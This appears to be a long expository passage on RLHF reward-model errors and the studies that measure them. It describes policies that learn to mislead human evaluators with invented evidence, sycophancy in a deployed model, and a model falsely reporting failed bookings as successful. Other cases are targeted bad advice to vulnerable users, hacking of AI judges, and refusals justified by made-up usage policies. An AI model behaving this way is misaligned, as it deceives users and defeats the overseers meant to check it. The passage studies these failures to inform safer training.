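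Lukas's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model learns to penalise such explanations in ordinary prose, but its training data hardly ever include one in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model could score that version highly without noticeably raising its training error.

The analysis proves that, even with the KL penalty, data from the starting model are unsafe for RLHF if every prompt has some bad answer that the model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Lukas expects real language models to meet this condition.

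These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model within the error limit would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that reward model. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case and leaves open how much this mechanism contributes to failures in practice.

### What on-policy labels change

Labels on the new policy's outputs quickly expose the bad answer in the example. If the policy gives the bad answer 98.5% of the time, about 30 of 1,000 random pairs contain one bad and one good answer. People would choose the good answer in about 22 of those, but the reward model predicted that the bad one would win almost every time. Most of the other pairs compare the bad answer with itself, so their labels add no information. Mixing in outputs from earlier policies, as Anthropic did, would give many more useful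 pairs.

Kim and colleagues explain why such rounds can work so well. If a batch is large enough, the updated policy lies closer to the target, so its outputs cover the target's outputs better and the next batch is more informative. Let C measure how poorly the policies within reach of the start may cover the target, R how far away the target may be, and ε the error that remains. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of labels needed are

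offline: C/ε²  on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 100,000 labels offline and about 4,000 on-policy. The offline figure is so high because poor coverage multiplies the number of labels needed for a given precision. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) describes the same restriction, that offline training can match only policies the dataset covers well.

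This seems to contradict Lukas, but the two analyses make different assumptions. Kim and colleagues assume that a fixed set of features describes the ideal policy, so a label on one answer also provides information about others with similar features. Lukas allows the reward model to be wrong about a rare answer without being wrong about anything else. Real reward models are somewhere in between. A penalty learned for the cat-emoji answer may carry over to other odd formats, or the policy may start producing one of those formats instead.

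In Lukas's setting, further rounds of labeling give no general guarantee. If there are enough bad policies whose outputs don't overlap, no data distribution is safe, including that of a fresh batch. On-policy labels show that the reward model is accurate on the kind of outputs the policy was producing when they were collected, but the next round of training changes the policy again.

Kim and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct. They note that if the labels are incorrect, the learned preferences converge to those of whoever supplies the labels. In that case, the faster method reaches v + b sooner.

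*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) finds that even unlimited, noiseless, online preferences can be too little to learn a nearly optimal policy, because a ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a cautious strategy always earns 5 points, while a bold one earns 6 points 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. The bold strategy wins 60% of comparisons but averages only 3.6 points. DFT labels avoid this problem because they give the size of an energy difference as well as its sign.

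### Can the policy change its reference?

A DFT result depends only on the atoms and the program's settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists factors that affect a human judgement, including the instructions, the interface, and the person's culture, expertise and fatigue. The difference is largely one of degree, because developers can record and standardise instructions as they would a program's settings. They cannot, however, set a labeller's fatigue.

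In the formula, a persuasive answer is one with a large b, even though a text can address its reader and an arrangement of atoms cannot address a functional. If people react to a given text in a fixed way, b is a fixed function of the text, and training finds texts with a large b much as a structure search finds arrangements for which the functional gives too low an energy. The range of possible errors is different, however. A structure search can exploit only the approximations in the functional, while a text can use flattery, invented evidence or a confident tone, and can combine them to suit the question. Experiments with human evaluators are needed to show how well trained policies succeed with these tactics.

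People differ in kind from a DFT program because they remember. The program returns the same energy whatever it calculated yesterday, but a person's answer may depend on outputs they have already seen, some of which the policy wrote. If so, the reference error changes from round to round. Dandekar and colleagues found a small effect of this sort when a video of a crash made people choose safer driving. They also cite earlier work in which small amounts of unrepresentative data biased people's preferences, and work on how people can form a preference while being asked for it. If that happens, there was no fixed v before the question, and the division between v and b is partly a matter of definition.

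Influence can also help if labellers learn to see through the persuasive answer. If its b falls from 1.5 to 0.9, the wrong answer's share after retraining drops from 94% to 4% at β = 0.1. If labellers instead get used to the style and b rises to 1.7, the share rises to 99%. A functional's errors, by contrast, don't change with use.

Ordinary RLHF also gives a policy no direct reward for changing people's standards, because the reward model scores each output separately, regardless of how it affects later judgments. Training directly rewards the policy for exploiting the b that people already have, so any shift in their standards is likely to be a side effect rather than deliberate. That would change if developers rewarded a policy for its success over a long relationship with the same person. Dandekar and colleagues chose their videos themselves, so their experiment doesn't show a policy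 shifting anyone's standards.

### Checks from outside the loop

Coupled-cluster theory and experiments can reveal systematic errors in DFT labels, much as checking a proof or running a program's tests can reveal them in people's judgements. For tasks like these, correcting a model with DFT and correcting one with human preferences differ only in how many cases someone can check. There may be no such check for a choice between a blunt answer and a gentle one, which would make the two methods different in kind.

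Some checks catch only fitting error. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split the preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the models, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The two models had different fitting errors, so the widening gap between their scores showed that the policy was exploiting errors in the first model. But the same labellers had produced both halves, so a bias they shared would have raised both scores together without widening the gap.

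Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Anthropic and Meta both had prompt writers judge the answers. To test the conjecture, a second group of labellers who didn't write the prompts could judge the same answers.

If a developer can detect the unwanted behaviour, correcting the reward is simple. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 points lowers the wrong answer's score to 1, the same as the correct answer's, and the wrong answer keeps its original 10% share. The penalty requires a detector that can tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. The preference labels don't contain that information,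 and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) corrects the labels instead. A language model estimates how likely it is that a bias influenced each choice, and the reward model treats suspect choices as less reliable. This improved the reward model even though the bias detection was imperfect. The paper also warns that it can be paternalistic for a language model to override what people explicitly said. People can check whether the language model was right to distrust a label when the question is factual, but in matters of taste the correction may only replace the labeller's preference with the language model's.

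## Evidence that trained policies win approval for wrong answers

In 2017, people trained a simulated robot to pick up an object by rewarding the behavior they judged successful. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators rewarded this. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, reports that the team dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. These helped because they changed what the evaluators could see. With more labels on the same view, evaluators would have kept rewarding the trick, since they were honestly judging what the camera showed them.

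The robot hand, like the copied summaries of 2019, is a case its developers happened to notice. To find out whether training makes people's judgements worse, researchers have to count how often people approve wrong outputs before and after training. This requires tasks with known answers.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, carried out this count for reading comprehension and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the team kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

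The study distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The policy trains only against the training reward, an automatic substitute for that verdict. The three rewards correspond roughly to v, v + b and v + b + e in the formula for the reward model's score.

For the reading questions, the team tried two training rewards. One was a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers with arguments. The other was a general reward model fitted to choices from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.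 Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and only 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

The team trained two seven-billion-parameter models with PPO. It then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to evaluate answers to the reading questions, and ten students with Python experience to evaluate the programs. For 250 problems per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

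| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same problems.

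An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than guessing, so a developer who reversed all those verdicts would have had more accurate labels. For programs, the formula for the information in a two-way choice gives about 0.10 bits per verdict before training and 0.005 after. These figures are rough because they rest on the assumption that right and wrong programs are equally common and equally easy to misjudge. They suggest that a developer would need about twenty times as many verdicts after training to learn as much about correctness. Even that many would be enough only if the evaluators' mistakes were independent, which is unlikely once a policy has learned what they overlook.

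Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions from both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the results. Error rates went up for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in the programming one, so a few gullible people did not cause the rise. With only ten programmers, however, the last result is barely significant (p = 0.049).

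Both the initial model and the trained model invented evidence for wrong answers, but evaluators found the trained model's evidence more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The initial model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed that its argument was unreliable. The trained model's arguments were more consistent.

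The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on those tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear layout made the error easy for evaluators to find.

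### The same training with a correct reward

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the oracle reward, which the policy earned only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged outputs for a random 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards.

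This control shows that whether PPO produces misleading outputs depends on the reward. It also shows that a correct answer can fail to convince people. For the reading questions, the oracle reward covered only the choice of option, so nothing improved the argument, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. For programs, where people check the output itself, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

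The main experiments kept the training reward fixed. Nobody collected labels on the trained model's outputs and refitted a reward model to them, so we can only infer what fresh labels would have done. Under the same time limit, evaluators approved 70% of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task and 47% of the initial model's. A reward model refitted to those verdicts would score the new style of argument higher. Fresh labels would still reduce any fitting error, and evaluators might learn not to be misled by the new style, especially if someone told them afterwards which verdicts had been wrong.

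### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score only how good an argument sounded, not whether the answer was correct. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the replication, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

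Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose along with reward during training, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the newer model and prompts but still without the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the policy needed the text to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original experiment, so the missing text can't fully explain that fall, although they attribute the reward hacking entirely to it. If the reward rose in this run while accuracy stayed near chance, the pattern is still much like the one Wen and colleagues reported.

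The replication did not include human evaluators, the task-specific reward model or a new run on programs. The flaw in the original setup is less serious for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the policy could write no more than 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense code.

Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that reinforcement-learning software commonly cuts texts short and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

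Limited time is a fair reason to use a reward model that can't check everything, but not to hide most of the passage from the policy. A policy that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better. The counts in the table are still valid measurements of how people judged these outputs, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the policy can often earn its reward by being right. They may apply better to problems too hard for the policy, where it is in much the same position as a model that has seen a tenth of the passage.

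### Ratings from ChatGPT users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in a product trained on its users' feedback. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

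The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this explanation an early assessment. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

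The model passed its review with good results on stored test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

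The trial couldn't correct the training because both relied on users' immediate approval. People who give an agreeable answer a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the model that gives more such answers. After the update had reached everyone, users' reactions helped expose the sycophancy that the ratings and the trial had missed. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear.

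Some errors from user ratings are easier to correct. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, and the share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version. In some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn. Users presumably wouldn't give "love" reactions to unnecessary goodbyes, so this looks like fitting error, and new ratings of those goodbyes should reduce it. The paper suggests also requiring a high helpfulness score.

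### Repeated training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, collected fresh labels on the latest policy's outputs in every round of training, which Wen's study did not do. They used language models to simulate the users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the current policy and rated its answers good or bad. The team then trained the policy on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations and used the new version in the next round.

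Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all of the test situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one situation, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. The largest model in the study, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

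The raters' standards were at fault, so fresh labels didn't stop this. But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so we can't tell from the experiment how many real people would do the same. The simulated users also never find out that they have no ticket. A real customer would discover the lie later and might complain, but a rating given at the end of the conversation would be too early to reflect that.

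Williams and colleagues trained a model on conversations about personal problems in which 2% of users rewarded bad advice and the other 98% rewarded sensible answers. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from their background information and gave them bad advice, while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

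Paid labellers are harder to target, because the policy usually knows nothing about the person judging its answer and can learn only what works on average. Williams and colleagues note an exception when labellers talk to the model themselves, as they did at Anthropic, because the conversation reveals something about the person. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement also increases sycophancy.

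### How persuasive current models are

The models in Wen's and Williams's main experiments had seven or eight billion parameters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive much more capable models are, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change after a chat on an unrelated topic.

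| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

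In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants hardly noticed inaccurate claims, since the share of these claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made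 things up.

These findings are only indirect evidence about preference labels. The researchers told the models to persuade, and a policy proposal has no correct answer, so a participant who changed their mind was not necessarily misled. But labellers, like these participants, read fluent text with many claims they have little time to check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked participants again five to ten months later. This would not help RLHF much, because labellers judge a response straight after reading it, when the effect is strongest.

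Limiting the length of answers might help more. If long answers persuade through the number of their claims, developers could have people compare shorter answers or check a few claims from each. The experiment supports that link only for attitudes, because its participants did not judge whether answers were correct.

### More time and better judges

Evaluators in Wen's reading experiment had three minutes, far too little time to read a passage of 5,000 tokens. At the reading speed assumed earlier for comparing Llama 2's answers, the passage would take about 16 minutes, so they could read less than a fifth of it. The correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Several readers with enough time can therefore answer the questions accurately, but those readers had not seen a model's argument for the wrong option. Wen and colleagues did not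 vary the time limit, so it is unknown how much of the loss in accuracy a longer one would prevent.

Of the two reading experiments, the one that used the task-specific reward model produced the larger rise in error rates. That reward model was trained to predict verdicts from people without a time limit, but its input did not include the passage, so it could not learn what those people had checked. The larger rise therefore doesn't show that extra time is no help.

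Evidence on expertise is also limited. Wen's programmers were experienced and could run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The study did not compare them with stronger or weaker programmers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that the user trial missed, but their unease was too vague to stop the release. In the persuasion experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These leads don't measure how much knowledge protects people against either kind of persuader.

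### Critiques and debate

A second AI system can help a judge by pointing out flaws that are hard to find. Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and co-workers of models that criticise their own outputs, and a 2024 paper by Nat McAleese and co-workers, which reported that AI critics help people catch bugs in AI-written code. Such help addresses the weakness in the programming experiment, where the evaluator accepted a wrong program because they didn't think of a test that would expose the error. Other researchers have had AI systems write test cases or break a task into smaller parts that people can check. But according to Wen and colleagues, only Saunders and co-workers tested their method on subtle, misleading errors.

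In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Results on reading comprehension are mixed. Alicia Parrish and co-workers found in 2022 that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard questions. Julian Michael and co-workers in 2023 and Akbir Khan and co-workers in 2024 found that debate helped judges who couldn't read the passage, and in Khan's study judges chose more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasiveness can thus improve a verdict when an equally persuasive opponent argues the other side. Khan's judges also had a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the passage, which would have exposed some of the evidence that Wen's models invented.

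Another approach is to look for deception in the model's internal activity, without asking a judge. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected deliberately planted flaws in code with a score of 99.3%, where chance is 50%. It did hardly better than chance on their own model's wrong programs.

A method that helps people judge a fixed set of outputs may work less well once a policy trains against it. Williams and colleagues tested this with an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which in each round removed from the training data the conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the harmful behaviour. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was much worse at recognising this as harmful.

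## Replacing people with an evaluator that can be queried at will

A developer who replaces human labellers with a program regains much of the convenience of DFT. The program can be a large reward model, a language model or a set of tests. It works at any hour, labels thousands of outputs at once and gives nearly the same answer each time for the same pair. But it also becomes the reference, so training will favour any output that it wrongly rates highly.

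### A large reward model in place of people

Training a policy for too long against a reward model makes the policy's outputs worse, an effect called overoptimisation. Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to most of these labels and trained policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising during training, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

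For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets the initial gain, and β determines how quickly overoptimisation reduces that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

Gao and colleagues used the curve to predict the benefit of repeated labelling. Suppose a developer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels and a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same, the total gain is

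k · R(d/k) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round reaches its best gold score of 1.4 at d = 2.7 and falls to 0.6 by d = 6. Four rounds of d = 1.5 each would reach 4.8 at the same total distance, because each round stops before its proxy becomes badly misleading. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they point out that it must fail if the rounds become too short.

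### Four rounds of relabelling

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. Their gold model had seven billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the proxies 70 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model supplied the preferences, and they trained a new proxy on those preferences. They then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 PPO steps.

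The four rounds together took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor and cost about $70 at the computing price assumed earlier. Anthropic's rounds with human labellers took about a week each. The low cost let Wolf and colleagues repeat most configurations eight times with different random seeds, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had compared single runs.

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. With relabelling and a restart from the original model each round, the gold score stayed positive even at large divergences. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most configurations improved little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

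The improvement did not depend on having more labels. In one configuration, the team trained the fourth proxy only on that round's 1,000 labels and restarted the policy from the original model. The first and fourth rounds used the same number of labels and the same starting policy, but the labels covered different outputs. The fourth round still did much better at large divergences. This is close to a controlled test of relabelling, although it had only four seeds.

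The benefit may be smaller with more labels per round. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. If the same was true of Wolf's first proxy, the later rounds had unusually large errors to correct.

Average scores also hide some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that, in every round, the two diverged again once the policy was far from its starting point.

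### What to carry over between rounds

After each round, a developer has old labels, old reward models and a partly trained policy. Wolf and colleagues tested several ways of using them.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new proxy | All rounds, the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward for the policy | The latest proxy, the average or minimum of all proxies' scores, or one proxy with averaged parameters | Little difference with small proxies |
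| Starting point for the policy | The original model, the latest policy, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

Using all the labels gave the fourth proxy 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, which may explain most of its advantage. A mixture of old and new labels that kept the total at 1,000 did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. But keeping all the labels makes each new proxy take longer to train than the last.

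Combining old proxies was more useful with larger proxies of 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, training on the average or minimum of their scores gave results close to those from pooling all the labels.

The policy's starting point mattered a lot. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their outputs had become too uniform for further training to improve the policies much. Policies that started from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover.

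Correcting the reward model does not always correct the policy, because a refitted reward model can only reinforce good outputs that the policy still produces. A refitted potential, by contrast, can push misplaced atoms back at the next time step. Restarting the policy from the original model removes its bad behavior but also discards its useful training. The MLIP package similarly restarts its simulation from the beginning after each refit.

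These rounds are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs produces the same reward model. An existing theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, which is not generally true of PPO.

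Both studies treat the gold score as the truth, so all the measured error is fitting error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

### Language models as labellers

A developer can also ask a language model which of two outputs is better, or have it score a single output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers an output with the probability that an AI system does. The AI labels can train a reward model in the usual way, or the AI judge can score every output while the policy trains, which is equivalent to running DFT at every time step. The second option removes the fitting error because there is no separate reward model.

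AI labels are cheap. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), models available online annotated 64 transcripts in 10 to 30 minutes for at most ¥0.66, or about ¥0.01 each. That task was simpler than most comparisons of outputs, and a judge that reasons before it answers needs more computation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 32 A100s to run such a judge, as many as it used to train the policy. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge's share would cost about $7,700 at $2 per GPU-hour. The judge scored at least 1.2 million outputs per run, for 0.6 cents or less each. At one minute per output, people would have needed more than 20,000 hours to score them.

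How well AI labels match human ones depends on the question. Studies often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether responses broke specific rules. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 between one person and another, so the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

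Models agreed less with people on broader questions. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of user interface design, kappa was 0.72 between experts but only 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and the human majority. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on overall preference 75.3% of the time, a kappa of 0.44. A majority vote of three AI judges matched the experts less often (69.2%).

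Some of this disagreement is a consistent bias. In the interface study, GPT-5.4 at first gave a positive verdict in 43% of cases where people gave a negative one. A one-sentence instruction to be more conservative raised kappa from 0.40 to the reported 0.48.

### Policies that learn to satisfy the judge

Agreement on a fixed set of outputs is weak evidence of how a judge will perform once a policy trains against it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a crude failure in which a policy ended up writing only opening phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." A judge with 72 billion parameters kept rewarding these phrases, even though it had the correct answers for comparison.

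Mathematics problems let researchers measure subtler failures. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw each solution but not the correct answer. The reward was the share of the judge's eight separate verdicts that favoured the solution. During training, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. Fresh labels could not prevent this, since the judge was already labelling every solution as the policy produced it.

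Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own judgments of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because the model had to answer without working through the problem. When it could reason first, it was right far more often, and the gap between approval and accuracy shrank to between 9 and 13 points because there were fewer wrong answers for it to approve.

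Judges that played no part in the training also approved more of the wrong answers after it, with approval rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. In one run, a panel that accepted an answer only if models from three families all agreed still approved 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. The panel could not detect an error that all its members shared, just as a committee of potentials fitted to the same functional cannot.

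Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's was a much better safeguard. It reduced approval of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. This works if the judge can solve the problem itself and the problem has a single correct answer, so it doesn't suit most questions of preference.

Stronger judges may resist hacking for longer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judge's approval rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never improved by more than four points. One approved solution correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to approve fewer wrong answers after it.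 With so few combinations, Wang could not determine whether the judge's own ability matters more than its advantage over the policy.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a larger gold judge, the openly available reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. Small judges that answered without reasoning led to ordinary overoptimisation, in which the policy's gold score eventually fell. Those that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning were better copies of a flawed reference, and they led to policies with very high gold scores.

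Those policies had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rated these responses highly, even though its prompt included an instruction meant to guard against such manipulation. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an eight-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

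This training succeeded by the standard that Gao and Wolf used, because the gold score went up. The better proxy had less fitting error, so the policy could exploit the reference error instead. A person who asked for a story would be unlikely to prefer a refusal based on an invented rule.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the exploitation through debate. They trained the same model to write solutions and to criticise them, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% rather than 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. Earlier debate experiments had mostly tested whether arguments help a judge with a fixed set of questions, but here the judge stayed reliable while the policy was being trained to maximise its approval.

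The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they prevent the critic from fully explaining a complicated error.

### Tests, proofs and known answers

A programmatic check applies fixed rules. It may compare a final answer with the correct one, run a program on chosen inputs, or verify that every step of a formal proof follows logically. Flattery and a confident tone do not affect the result. Under the same conditions, the check returns the same result every time, whatever it has checked before, which makes it the closest counterpart to a DFT program.

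Researchers in three of the mathematics studies also trained policies with known answers as the reward.

| Study | Reward from an AI judge | Reward from known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then declined | Accuracy peaked at 77.3% |
| Zhou | Approval rose, accuracy stayed flat | Approval stayed flat, accuracy rose by 3 points |
| Wang, larger policy | No detectable gain in accuracy | Accuracy rose by 5.4 points |

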